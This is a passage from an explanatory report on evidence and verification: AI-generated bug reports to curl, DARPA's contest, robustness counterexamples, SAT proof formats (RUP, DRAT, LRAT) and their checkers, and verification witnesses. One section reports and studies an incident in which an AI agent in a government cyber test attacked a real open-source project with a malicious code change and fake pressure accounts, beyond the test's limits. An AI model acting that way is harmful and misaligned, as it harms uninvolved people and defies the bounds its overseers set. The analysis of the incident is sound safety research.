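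Such reports cost more to check than to produce, the reverse of the usual case. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour.

Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 24 October 2026 that curl was receiving about ten reports a day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report problems of Low or Medium severity publicly on GitHub. Only High and Critical problems stay private until a fix is ready. More than 90% of the reports in recent years fell below High. Stenberg doesn't expect the new policy to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. The drawback is that attackers learn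 of the minor problems earlier.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, avoided most of these difficulties in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams entered automated systems that searched open-source programs for flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. To get credit for a flaw, a system had to submit an input and name both the test program to run it in and the sanitizer that would report the error. The organisers' computers then ran the input. If the task concerned a recent change to a program, the input also had to cause no error in the older version, which showed that the change had introduced the flaw. The systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 that nobody had planted.

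A project like curl can also ask for inputs, but it can't rely on a sanitizer alone to decide whether a report is valid. If curl sent a password to the wrong server, it would put users in danger without breaking any memory rule, so standard sanitizers wouldn't detect it. In DARPA's contest, a sanitizer error in a test program counted even if no real application would ever use the code that way. DARPA could define flaws in advance because it was running a contest, but curl's maintainers answer to users, who care about harm.

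### A valid counterexample that is no error

Image classifiers are commonly required to have local robustness, which means that a network must give the same label to an image and to all images that differ from it only slightly. If the network gives a slightly altered image a different label, that image is a counterexample. Anyone who has the network can check it by measuring the difference between the two images and running the network on both. However, a specification that can be checked mechanically may not capture what matters.

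Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected such counterexamples for handwritten digits in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. In one, the original image was a 0 that already looked a little like a 6. After a slight alteration the network read it as a 6, and a person might well do the same. The counterexample violates the property as written, but an expert would agree with the network. For one network, the researchers examined all 695 counterexamples with the smaller of two permitted alterations and found the new label reasonable in 79 cases, about 11%. For a network that classifies colour photographs, they found it reasonable in 35 of 615, about 6%.

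Such inspection relies on the human judgement that a mechanical specification was supposed to replace, so Afzal and colleagues tried using a panel of nine other networks as the expert. They treated a label as reasonable if at least three of the nine chose it. A panel of similar networks is a weak substitute for a person. For the digit network, the panel accepted the new label in 48 cases, but the people who checked its decisions agreed with only 35 of them and found another 44 that it had missed.

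They then weakened the requirement so that the network could give an altered image any label that the panel considered reasonable for the original. The verifier had proved that no counterexample existed around 294 of the images under the old requirement, and it proved this for 307 under the new one. The network was the same in both experiments, so its apparent flaws around the additional 13 images had come from the old requirement.

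### What a transcript settles

Reports about AI models usually rely on transcripts. A transcript records the text that a model received, the text it produced and any actions it took through other programs. If the record is genuine, it settles that an output occurred. Reproducing the output is harder, because language models normally choose each piece of text partly at random. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can instead calculate how likely the recorded output was. But unless the system restricts the model's choices, every possible text has some probability above zero. It therefore means little that a model can produce an output, and people usually want to know how often it does. (How to estimate a small probability of this kind, such as that of leaking a secret, belongs to the section on audits that find nothing.)

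It can also be unclear whether a transcript shows a failure. No sanitizer detects deception, so researchers with thousands of transcripts often use another AI model as a judge. If 10 transcripts in 10,000 show real deception, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 110 transcripts, and only 10 of those flags will be right. A person can check each flag by reading the transcript, but a claim about the roughly 9,890 unflagged transcripts depends on the judge's accuracy. In its review of earlier incidents, Anthropic had its model Claude read 9.2 million transcripts, far more than people could check.

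### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated company network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted a malicious code change to a real, unrelated open-source project. It had also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused.

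The logs are enough to confirm that this happened. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions in them that went outside the limits of the test, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Some of the evidence also existed outside AISI, because the code change was public and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. But the full transcripts contain sensitive information about real people, so only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could study them unredacted. AISI is also sharing them with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Everyone else has to trust AISI's account of what the transcripts contain.

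We can't tell from the 19 actions how often models behave like this. Most of them came from a single agent pursuing a single plan, so they are far from 19 independent events. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) calls the split between the two companies' models "a count, not a rate". The comparison also doesn't mean much because AISI had not shown that it tested the models under matching conditions.

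The logs show that a mistake in the instructions can't explain every case. In some runs, the mistake had made the task look impossible without going beyond its limits, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed. The agent may also have broken them because it took its victims for part of the exercise. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026) reports that the agent called them "personas" but had also written that GitHub seemed to be "genuinely real". Nobody could tell from the original run what the agent would have done with clearer information.

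To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task from just before the malicious submission. In long tasks, the software regularly replaces the model's earlier work with a summary, so they could change what the model knew by editing the summary. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. The researchers ran 25 replays of up to 50 turns for each of nine amounts of added information.

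Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with the full 16 additions. In separate trials, researchers stopped the replay and asked it about the attack instead. With only about four additions, it answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. A lack of information therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in the replays. When the summary also contained a section with an instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

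These rates come from the replays, which differed from the original run in more than the added information. Järviniemi and colleagues had removed misleading words such as "persona" from every summary, and the internet was simulated. They also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic also ran replays, from a particular point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% doesn't contradict AISI's result, which is about continuing an attack rather than starting one.

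The results also depended on how the questions were worded. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only the Claude models Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

To see whether the behaviour extended beyond this incident, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% or less, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, which may partly explain their low rates. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions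 were fabricated.

Claude Opus 5 labelled all of the more than 5,000 transcripts from the experiments. It also ran the simulations and was one of the models tested, so any blind spot it has could affect the results in several ways.

Readers can judge some of the evidence for themselves. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant. Real programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the argument fails. But the finding that this argument appeared in 90% of the model's answers relies on Opus 5's labels. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task. They call their evidence for this indirect because neither the logs nor the replays show how Anthropic trained the model.

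## How does a solver prove that a logical formula has no solution?

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable. If it finds a satisfying assignment, it prints that assignment as a certificate. For a long time, a solver that found the formula unsatisfiable printed only its verdict. *SAT Competition 2013* (Balint, Belov and colleagues, 2013) lists eight formulas that a solver declared unsatisfiable because of a bug, each in under two seconds. No other solver had solved any of the eight, so comparing answers would not have exposed the mistake.

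Many solvers can now write a proof while they search, and a separate program checks it afterwards. The proof formats are closely based on how solvers work.

### Learned clauses as proof steps

A modern solver guesses the value of a letter and works out what follows. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. Making it true may leave another clause with only one possible alternative, and so on. This process, called unit propagation, ends when nothing more follows or when every alternative in some clause is false, which is a conflict. After a conflict, the solver works out which guesses led to it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and undoes some of the guesses. The learned clause keeps the solver from repeating the mistake elsewhere in the search. If a conflict doesn't depend on any guesses, the formula is unsatisfiable.

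A checker can confirm a learned clause without knowing how the solver found it. The checker assumes that every alternative in the clause is false and then runs unit propagation. If this leads to a conflict, the assumption was wrong, so the clause follows from the formula. This method is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. The checker adds each confirmed clause to the formula and can use it to confirm later ones. A list of the learned clauses in order, ending with the empty clause, is therefore a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

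These four clauses rule out all four combinations of a and b:

1. a or b
2. not a or b
3. a or not b
4. not a or not b

The proof has two steps, and the first adds the clause "b". To check it, assume that b is false. Clause 1 then forces a to be true, which makes both alternatives in clause 2 false. This is a conflict, so "b" becomes clause 5. The second step adds the empty clause, which has no alternatives, so there is nothing to assume. Clause 5 makes b true, clause 3 then forces a to be true, and both alternatives in clause 4 are false, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

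In the usual file format, numbers stand for letters, a minus sign means "not" and a 0 ends each clause. With a as 1 and b as 2, the whole proof is

```
2 0
0
```

The first line, "b", is necessary because unit propagation has to start from a clause with only one alternative, and none of the original clauses has just one.

RUP proofs are short because they omit the reasoning within each step, whereas older formats recorded every use of the resolution rule. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020), the competition no longer accepted the older formats because such proofs were too complicated to produce and took too much space, and no participant in recent years had wanted to supply one. RUP proofs are also easy to check in principle, and *DRUP checker* offers a simple checker of slightly more than 100 lines. However, each RUP step expands into a modest number of resolution steps,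 so Haken's exponential bound for the pigeonhole formulas also applies to RUP proofs.

### Steps that may remove solutions

Some solvers use methods that RUP doesn't cover. For example, if a formula treats all pigeons alike, a solver may consider only arrangements in which they appear in a particular order. A clause that imposes this order doesn't follow from the formula, because other arrangements might also be solutions. But adding it doesn't change whether a solution exists.

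Resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT) steps allow such clauses. The proof marks one alternative in the new clause as the pivot. The checker then finds every clause in the formula that contains the pivot's opposite and combines each one with the new clause by applying the resolution rule to the pivot. The step is valid if every combination either passes the RUP check or contains both a letter and its opposite, which makes it always true.

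The simplest RAT steps introduce a new letter. Suppose the formula is the single clause "a or b", and the proof introduces w as an abbreviation for "a and b". It does this with three clauses:

- "w or not a or not b", with pivot w. No clause contains "not w" yet, so there is nothing to check.
- "not w or a", with pivot "not w". Only the previous clause contains w, and the combination is "a or not a or not b", which is always true.
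- "not w or b", with pivot "not w". The combination contains both b and "not b", so it is always true as well.

Before these steps, six assignments to the three letters satisfied the formula, because three combinations of a and b worked and w could be either true or false. Afterwards only three are left, because a and b now determine w. For instance, making a and b true and w false satisfied the old formula but doesn't satisfy the new one. The two formulas therefore aren't equivalent, but both are satisfiable.

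A RAT step never removes a formula's last solution. Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula but not the new clause. Every alternative in the new clause is then false, including the pivot. Changing the value of the pivot's letter makes the new clause true. This can make another clause false only if that clause contains the pivot's opposite. The check established that combining any such clause with the new one gives a clause that is true whenever the formula is. Since every alternative in the new clause was false before the change, the combined clause must have a true alternative from the other clause, and the change doesn't affect it. The altered assignment therefore satisfies both the old formula and the new clause.

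In the example with w, every solution for a and b survived. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) points out that this always holds when the pivot belongs to a new letter. It can fail when the pivot belongs to an old one. The clause "a" is a valid RAT addition to the formula "a or b", because no clause contains "not a", but it removes the solution in which only b is true. A RAT proof can therefore show that a formula has no solutions, but counting solutions requires stricter rules.

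In return, proofs can be much shorter. New letters made Cook's short pigeonhole proof possible. *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken* (Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo, 2020) mentions two other techniques that RAT steps can express but that would make a proof exponentially longer if it used only RUP steps. One exploits symmetries, as in the pigeon example, and the other solves systems of equations about whether sums are odd or even.

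### Why proofs also record deletions

A solver regularly discards learned clauses that seem useless, because keeping them all would soon exhaust its memory. A checker that kept them all would waste most of its time on clauses the solver had already discarded. Proofs therefore include lines that start with "d", each of which marks a clause for the checker to delete. The DRAT format ("deletion resolution asymmetric tautology") combines RUP, RAT and deletion.

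Deleting a clause only removes a requirement, so it can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. Deleting too much may make a later step fail, but it can't make the checker accept a false claim. Deletion can also make a RAT step possible, because the checker has to consider every remaining clause that contains the pivot's opposite. *Two Flavors of DRAT* (Rebola-Pardo and Biere, 2019) gives a proof that introduces a letter w in one clause, deletes that clause and then defines w differently. Without the deletion, the new definition would fail the check.

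In *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, Heule (2016) says the format was designed partly to make proofs compact and easy for solvers to write. Most solvers only need to log each clause they add or delete, but the checker then has to work out which clauses lead to each conflict. DRAT-trim, the standard checker, saves some of this work by going through the proof backwards from the empty clause. It marks the clauses it needs along the way and checks only those, skipping the many learned clauses that play no part in the final contradiction. But fast propagation requires complicated data structures, and in 2019 DRAT-trim had 1,600 lines of C code, which is far less than a solver has but still a lot for a program that everyone has to trust.

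### Hints that replace the search

With the LRAT format, the checker doesn't have to search for the clauses that unit propagation needs. The format numbers all clauses and adds a list of hints to each RUP step, naming those clauses in the order they are needed. The last hint names the clause where the conflict occurs. The hints for the four-clause example are as follows.

| Number | New clause | Hints | What the checker does |
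|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | b | 1, 2 | Assumes b is false. Clause 1 makes a true, and clause 2 fails. |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 makes b true, clause 3 makes a true, and clause 4 fails. |

The file has one line for each step. It gives the number of the new clause, the clause itself and the hints, with a 0 after the clause and another after the hints:

```
5 2 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

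The checker only has to look up the named clauses and confirm that each forces the value of a letter, until the last one fails. For a RAT step, the checker also needs hints for each combination. The hints can come from the solver or from a program that converts a DRAT proof. Neither needs to be trustworthy, since a sound checker rejects a step whose hints don't lead to a conflict.

The proof format can greatly affect checking time. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo cite Schur Number Five, which asks how far one can colour the whole numbers with five colours so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour. Solving it took just over 14 years of processor time, and checking the proof with a DRAT checker took 20.5 years. By contrast, *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking LRAT proofs from the solver CaDiCaL is now faster than solving.

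*SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026) describes an algebra problem for which solvers wrote proofs with and without hints. For the largest unsatisfiable case, DRAT-trim would have needed more than 50 days to check the solver Gimsatul's proof, which had no hints, and the GRAT tools ran out of memory. Another solver, MallobSat, wrote a proof with hints for the same formula, and a formally verified checker accepted it in 50 minutes. The two proofs came from different solvers, so hints may not account for the whole difference.

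### How the competition came to demand proofs

The SAT Competition, which compares solvers on hundreds of formulas, did much to spread these formats. It held tracks for solvers that produced proofs in 2007, 2009 and 2011. SAT Competition (2013) made proofs compulsory in the sequential tracks reserved for unsatisfiable formulas. An answer there counted only if the organisers' checker accepted its proof, but a rejected proof didn't disqualify the solver. Solvers could still compete without proofs in tracks that mixed satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

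The organisers accepted several formats in 2013, but every participant chose one based on RUP. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), DRAT became the only accepted format the following year. The change was easy for participants because every RUP proof is also a DRAT proof.

In 2016 the requirement was extended to the Main track, which mixes satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo (2017) explain in *SAT Competition 2016* that an "unsatisfiable" answer in this track counted only with a valid DRAT proof, while in the other tracks no proof was needed. This kept out at least one strong solver, BreakIDCOMiniSatPS, which exploited symmetries but couldn't write proofs. It entered only the No-Limits track, which it won decisively. A way to express symmetry breaking in DRAT had existed since 2015, but the solver's developers would have had to implement it.

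The SAT Competition (2018) rules required all Main-track solvers to provide certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers. The 2020 rules announced proofs from all Main-track participants as that year's requirement, although it was no longer new. The penalty for a bad proof was still changing. *SAT Race 2019* (Heule, Järvisalo and Suda, 2019) reports that in the 2019 contest, a failed proof check counted as a timeout, whereas an incorrect satisfying assignment led to disqualification. The paper calls this a rule for the transition period.

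The 2026 SAT Competition rules disqualify a solver from all awards if the checker finds one of its proofs incorrect. Solvers in every track must print a satisfying assignment when they answer "satisfiable", but only the Main track requires a proof when they answer "unsatisfiable". The Parallel and Cloud tracks still don't, even though their solvers are more complicated.

Bryant and colleagues consider the requirement a success. They write that solvers have become noticeably more reliable since 2016 and that wrong answers are now rare, even on previously untested formulas. The effect of proofs is hard to separate from that of other improvements, but when a solver's proof fails, its developer learns about the bug even if the answer is right.

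### Three ways to check a proof in 2026

Participants in the SAT Competition's Main track can now choose between three sets of tools. According to the competition's output rules, each set begins with a program that reads the solver's proof, and the organisers provide a formally verified checker for each.

| Option | What the solver writes | First program | Verified checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | DRAT, or an extension with more general steps | dpr-trim | cake_lpr |
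| GRAT | DRAT | gratgen | gratchk |
| VeriPB | steps that may use inequalities | VeriPB | CakePB |

The first program, gratgen, does the difficult part, such as finding hints, and users don't have to trust it. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes instructions for adding GRAT proofs to a solver, which warn that gratgen may report a proof as verified, but only the later result from gratchk counts.

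VeriPB differs most from the other two because it works with inequalities, like the cutting planes system from the section on why absence is harder to show. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026), in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026*, explain that it turns each clause of an ordinary formula into an inequality. The clause "x or not y or z", for example, becomes x + (1 − y) + z ≥ 1. RUP works for inequalities too. The checker assumes the opposite of the new inequality and works out which values the other inequalities then force the letters to take. VeriPB handles RAT steps with a rule that can add an inequality even if it doesn't follow from the formula.

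A solver that uses only standard techniques gains nothing from VeriPB, as Anders and colleagues acknowledge. VeriPB becomes useful when a solver counts how many variables are true, solves equations about whether sums are odd or even, or exploits symmetries. The proof can then record the solver's reasoning directly, without a translation into a long series of clauses.

It can also certify that a solution is the best possible. Once the solver has found a solution, the proof may add an inequality that requires a strictly better one. If this leads to a contradiction, no better solution exists.

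### What proofs cost

A few runs in the 2014 competition produced proofs larger than 100 gigabytes, the limit of the machines' local storage. The organisers later allowed a binary version of DRAT that takes about a third of the space.

Two years later a mathematical problem required far more. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked how far one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, has a single colour. It is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825. A colouring that shows the first fits into 978 bytes, at one bit per number. The proof of the second took up about 200 terabytes, or roughly 200 billion times as much. (The size depends on the method, so a much shorter proof may exist.)

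DRAT proofs can contain hundreds of millions of steps, partly because they are repetitive. A mathematician proves a lemma once and then refers to it, but a DRAT proof has to repeat the steps whenever the same pattern occurs with different variables. Bryant and colleagues propose an extended format in which a proof can state a lemma with placeholders and apply it wherever it fits. Their program then translates the result into ordinary DRAT, so existing checkers work without changes. The translation introduces new variables that stand for all the applications at once, so the proof of the lemma still appears only once.

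The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) shows the computing resources that proofs require in a contest. Its problems consist of inequalities like those in VeriPB, and proofs are optional. Each solver had one hour of processor time per problem, while VeriPB and CakePB had five hours to check the proof, which could be up to 100 gigabytes long. The solvers wrote more than 5 terabytes of proofs in total, of which 700 gigabytes supported a final answer.

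Solvers lost surprisingly little performance by writing proofs. The best solver in the certified track for problems without an objective solved 392 of 492 problems while writing proofs and 393 without writing them. It answered that no solution existed for 249 of the 392, and the checker confirmed 244 of those answers. On problems that required finding the best solution, counting only certified answers changed the ranking. One version of the solver RoundingSat gave 319 answers and another gave 318, but the second had more certified answers, 317 to 308.

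Local-PB, the solver that won both main tracks, doesn't appear in the certified rankings. The organisers compared the solvers' answers with each other and with earlier results, but they warn that they couldn't check every claim that a solution was the best or that none existed.

Storing proofs was a problem even for the organisers, whose new machines could each run 16 solvers at once. Each solver could write up to 50 megabytes of proof per second, and together they produced data faster than the file server could store it. The organisers wrote a file system that compresses proofs in memory before storing them. It used as many resources as three solvers, so each machine ran only 13.

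### Proofs from thousands of processors

The most powerful solvers run on many processor cores, with each thread searching differently and sending useful learned clauses to the others. This makes proofs harder to write, since a step in one thread may rely on a clause from another, which may itself rely on a clause from a third. *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving* (Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, 2026) describes two earlier solutions.

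In the first approach, published in 2023, every thread keeps its own log. After the search, the solver traces the final contradiction back through all the logs and writes the steps that led to it into a single proof. In tests with 1,520 cores, assembling the proof took about as long as solving on average, and checking it took about twice as long, because one checker had to read it from beginning to end.

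The second solution checks the steps while the solver is running. Each thread sends every learned clause, with its hints, to its own checker. If the clause is valid, the checker returns it with a fingerprint that only the checkers can compute. The thread can then share both with other threads, whose checkers verify the fingerprint and accept the clause without checking it again. This reduces the overhead at least tenfold, but it leaves no proof. As with an interactive proof, anyone who didn't observe the run must either trust those who did or repeat it.

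SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026), a report from the research group behind MallobSat, extends real-time checking to incremental solving, where a user repeatedly adds clauses and calls the solver again. On up to 1,216 cores, the checking added about 33% to the running time.

Götz and colleagues wanted a proof that people can keep and that many processors can check together. In their format, PalRUP, each thread writes its own proof file and marks every clause it imported. A separate checker goes through the steps in each file and provisionally accepts the imported clauses. The checkers then send each imported clause to the checker of the file that should contain its derivation, and that checker confirms that the derivation is there.

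This leaves a possible loophole in which two clauses support only each other, even though each file looks correct. One file might derive a clause from a second clause it imported, while another file derived the second clause from the first. PalRUP prevents this by numbering the clauses across all files and requiring each derived clause to have a higher number than every clause it depends on. Following the dependencies backwards then always leads to smaller numbers and finally to the original formula.

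Götz and colleagues tested the PalRUP format on the 400 formulas of the 2025 SAT Competition, with five minutes for solving and five for checking. On 768 cores, MallobSat solved 317 formulas while writing proofs and 318 without. With 3,072 cores, the median proof was about 128 gibibytes. The largest was nearly 2 tebibytes, for a formula with only 273 letters. Solving that formula took 258 seconds, and checking the proof took 127.

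The proofs are so large partly because nobody removes the unnecessary steps. Nobody has yet formally proved the three checking programs correct, although Götz and colleagues kept them small and simple to make that feasible.

### When the checker is wrong

A formally verified checker comes with a proof, checked by a proof assistant, that it accepts a solver's proof only if the formula is unsatisfiable. Unverified checkers can have simple bugs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports three such bugs, found by testing existing tools against checkers that AI agents had written and verified.

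The program lrat-check, which comes with DRAT-trim, had a bug that made it accept an empty clause even if the hints didn't lead to a conflict or there were no hints. It would therefore confirm that "a or b" and "not a or b" contradict each other, although both are true when b is true. Another checker, lrat-trim, accepted a proof that misused a clause containing both a letter and its opposite. DRAT-trim read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, as some programming languages do. It took −010 to mean −8 instead of −10, so it found a contradiction between letter 8 being true and letter 10 being false.

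A solver is unlikely to trigger these bugs by accident, since hardly any would write −010. They matter more if someone is trying to get a false claim accepted. Philipp reported them on 18 November 2026. By 21 November, the maintainer of lrat-trim had confirmed that the latest release was affected, though the development version already rejected the faulty proof. Nobody had yet answered the DRAT-trim report. Someone else had reported the lrat-check bug before Philipp did and proposed a fix.

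Verified checkers used to be slow but are getting faster. Philipp's checker took about as long as the unverified lrat-trim on one thread, and 0.38 times as long on eight. On smaller proofs it was about eight times faster than cake_lpr. However, cake_lpr's correctness proof covers its machine code, whereas Philipp's checker relies on the Rust compiler to translate it correctly.

A correctness proof also covers only what its theorem describes. In an early version of Philipp's checker, the theorem didn't cover the lines that print the verdict. Swapping the program's two exits would have made it print "verified" for every proof it rejected, and the program would still have passed verification. The theorem now covers the choice between the exits. It also covers reading the file, so it applies to the bytes of the input rather than to a formula that another program extracted from them.

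### A format and its tools disagree

For years, most DRAT checkers departed from the definition of DRAT by ignoring deletions of unit clauses, meaning clauses that currently force a letter to have a particular value. Suppose that a proof adds the clause "x", deletes it, and then has a step that works only if x is true. That step is invalid by the definition, but these checkers accepted it. They ignored the deletions for speed, because a checker keeps a running list of forced letters and may have to reconsider much of it after removing a clause that forced one of them.

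Many solvers recorded such deletions in their proofs without really carrying them out. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo found this mistake in solvers based on the program MiniSat, which made up 30 of the 36 entries in the 2018 competition. The checker mistakenly ignored these deletions, so the two mistakes cancelled out, but a large fraction of the competition's proofs were still incorrect by the official definition. The researchers don't know which mistake came first.

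Ignoring deletions didn't cause checkers to accept false claims. Rebola-Pardo and Biere show that ignoring a deletion is equivalent to removing a line from the proof and checking the rest. If the shortened proof is correct, the formula is unsatisfiable, even if the original proof was flawed. However, a checker that ignores a deletion will reject a correct proof if a later RAT step is valid only because of that deletion.

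Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo wrote a checker called rate that follows the definition and is about as fast as the others. It rejected so many proofs that other tools accepted that they had to show rate wasn't at fault. For each rejected proof, rate produces a small certificate that identifies an invalid step, and a separate program checks that certificate. VeriPB also carries out every deletion and, unlike some DRAT checkers, doesn't fill in clauses that the solver failed to log.

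### A valid proof of the wrong formula

A proof shows only that a particular formula is unsatisfiable. If someone made a mistake in translating the question of whether a program has a certain flaw into that formula, the program may still have the flaw. Checking the proof can't reveal the mistake, because the proof is correct for the formula it was given.

Philipp found that Sundance, a solver for program verification, could produce a valid proof for the wrong formula. Its input is a script that can add assumptions, withdraw them and check whether the remaining ones are satisfiable. Sundance ignored the commands that withdraw assumptions and treated the whole script as one problem. When the only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, Sundance still answered "unsatisfiable" and supplied a proof. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the formula that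 Sundance had built. To prevent this, a checker must read the original script and confirm that the proof starts from the right assumptions.

Sometimes researchers add unproved clauses on purpose. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes a search for all solutions to a problem. Extra clauses block parts of the search so that every run eventually ends with "unsatisfiable". These clauses don't follow from the formula, so the proof marks them as trusted additions, which the checker accepts without checking them. The result is therefore no more reliable than the separate argument for those clauses.

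Mistakes in translation are easier to catch when the formula is satisfiable. In the earlier algebra problem, the researchers also found an assignment that satisfied one of their formulas. They translated it back into tables for addition, multiplication and powers, and used a small program to test the required laws directly on these tables. If the formula had left out one of the laws, this test could have revealed the omission. An unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying assignment to translate back, so the researchers have to check the translation itself, either by reading it carefully or by proving it correct.

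## What does a program verifier hand over when it says a program is correct?

A SAT solver's proof is about one formula of fixed length. A program with a loop may run for any number of steps, and a proof about a formula that describes its first 100 passes through the loop doesn't cover the 101st. If a verifier declares such a program correct, its evidence has to cover every possible pass.

Users have good reason to ask for that evidence. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares automatic verifiers every year on programs whose expected verdicts the organisers have recorded. Strejček's *Verification Witnesses, SV-COMP, and Test-Comp* counts 72 verifiers that entered the competition's overall category from 2018 to 2023, of which only 6 gave no wrong answers. In 2024, 2 out of 17 gave none.

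Most verdicts in the competition must therefore come with a witness, a file in a standard format. A violation witness accompanies the verdict "faulty" and describes how the program fails. A correctness witness accompanies the verdict "correct" and supplies invariants, which are conditions that hold every time the program reaches a given point. Separate checkers, called validators, then examine the file.

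### Directions to a failure

One of Strejček's examples is a short program that reads a number n between 0 and 255 and then reads n more numbers in the same range, adding each to a sum s. It then calls an error function if s is smaller than the last number it read. The program can reach this call because it stores s in a single byte, which wraps round to 0 at 256. Without the wraparound, s could never be smaller than any of the numbers added, since none of them is negative. If n is 2 and the next two numbers are 224 and 63, the sum is 287, but the program stores 31, which is less than 63.

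A violation witness for this program can list the inputs 2, 224 and 63. The validator follows the program with these inputs and reaches the error function.

A complete record of a failing run is rarely so short. Besides the inputs and the order in which the threads ran, it would have to include the addresses where the program stored its data. It would also need the order in which the program evaluated its expressions, since C doesn't specify whether f1() or f2() runs first in f1() + f2(). In another of Strejček's examples, both functions change the same variable, which ends up as 3, 4, 5 or 6 depending on the order of evaluation.

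The current witness format, published in 2024, describes a program run by a few waypoints. A waypoint can be a condition that holds at a certain line, a branch the program takes, a function it enters or a value a function returns. The last waypoint is the statement where the failure occurs. The witness can also list waypoints that the run must avoid. Many runs may fit the description, and the witness is valid if at least one of them violates the property.

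The less detail a witness contains, the more work it leaves for the validator. Suppose the witness for the summing program gives only n = 2. The error then occurs whenever the other two numbers add up to at least 256, which is true of 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs, so the validator will soon find one. Another witness might give only the route into the loop, out of it and on to the error function. Strejček calls such a witness "valid, but not very useful", since the validator has to find all the inputs itself. Rejecting a vague witness can be harder still, because the validator has to show that no run that fits the description fails.

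### One condition for every pass

Correctness witnesses are easiest to understand from a small loop. In this program, n is an input, and i and s are unsigned numbers, meaning that they can't be negative:

```
unsigned i = 0, s = 0;
while (i < n) {
    i = i + 1;
    s = s + 2;
}
assert(s == 2 * i);
```

The last line is an assertion, a condition that the programmer expects to be true at that point. The specification is that it never fails. A suitable invariant is s = 2i, which holds every time the program tests whether i < n. Confirming this and using it to prove the program correct takes three checks:

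1. The invariant holds at the start, because i and s are both 0 and 0 = 2 × 0.
2. It survives a pass. If s = 2i before the pass, the new value of s is 2i + 2, which is twice the new value of i, i + 1.
3. It implies the assertion. The loop ends at one of the tests, so s = 2i is still true there, and this is exactly what the assertion requires.

Together these checks cover every n, however many passes the loop makes.

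The second check has to use the computer's arithmetic. Unsigned numbers in C wrap round, but s = 2i still holds because both sides wrap in the same way. The condition "s is at least as large as i" is true in ordinary arithmetic, but it isn't an invariant with 32-bit numbers because s wraps round to 0 when i reaches 2^31.

An invariant can also be true but too weak. "s is even" holds at the start, since 0 is even, and stays true after each pass, since adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. But it fails the third check because it doesn't rule out s being 4 when i is 7. The assertion would fail in that state, even though the program never reaches it.

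The condition "s is not 7" is always true, because s is always even, but it fails the second check on its own. If s were 5, the condition would hold before the pass and fail after it. Proving the condition requires adding another, such as "s is even". An invariant that passes the first two checks on its own is called inductive.

Each of the three checks can be written as a formula for a SAT solver. For the second check, the formula has a Boolean variable for each bit of i and s, and a satisfying assignment would give values of i and s for which s = 2i is true before a pass through the loop and false after it. No such values exist, so the solver can supply a proof of unsatisfiability like those in the previous section. The invariant and three such proofs would make a complete certificate that the assertion never fails, as long as the translation from C into formulas is correct.

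### What a valid witness may leave out

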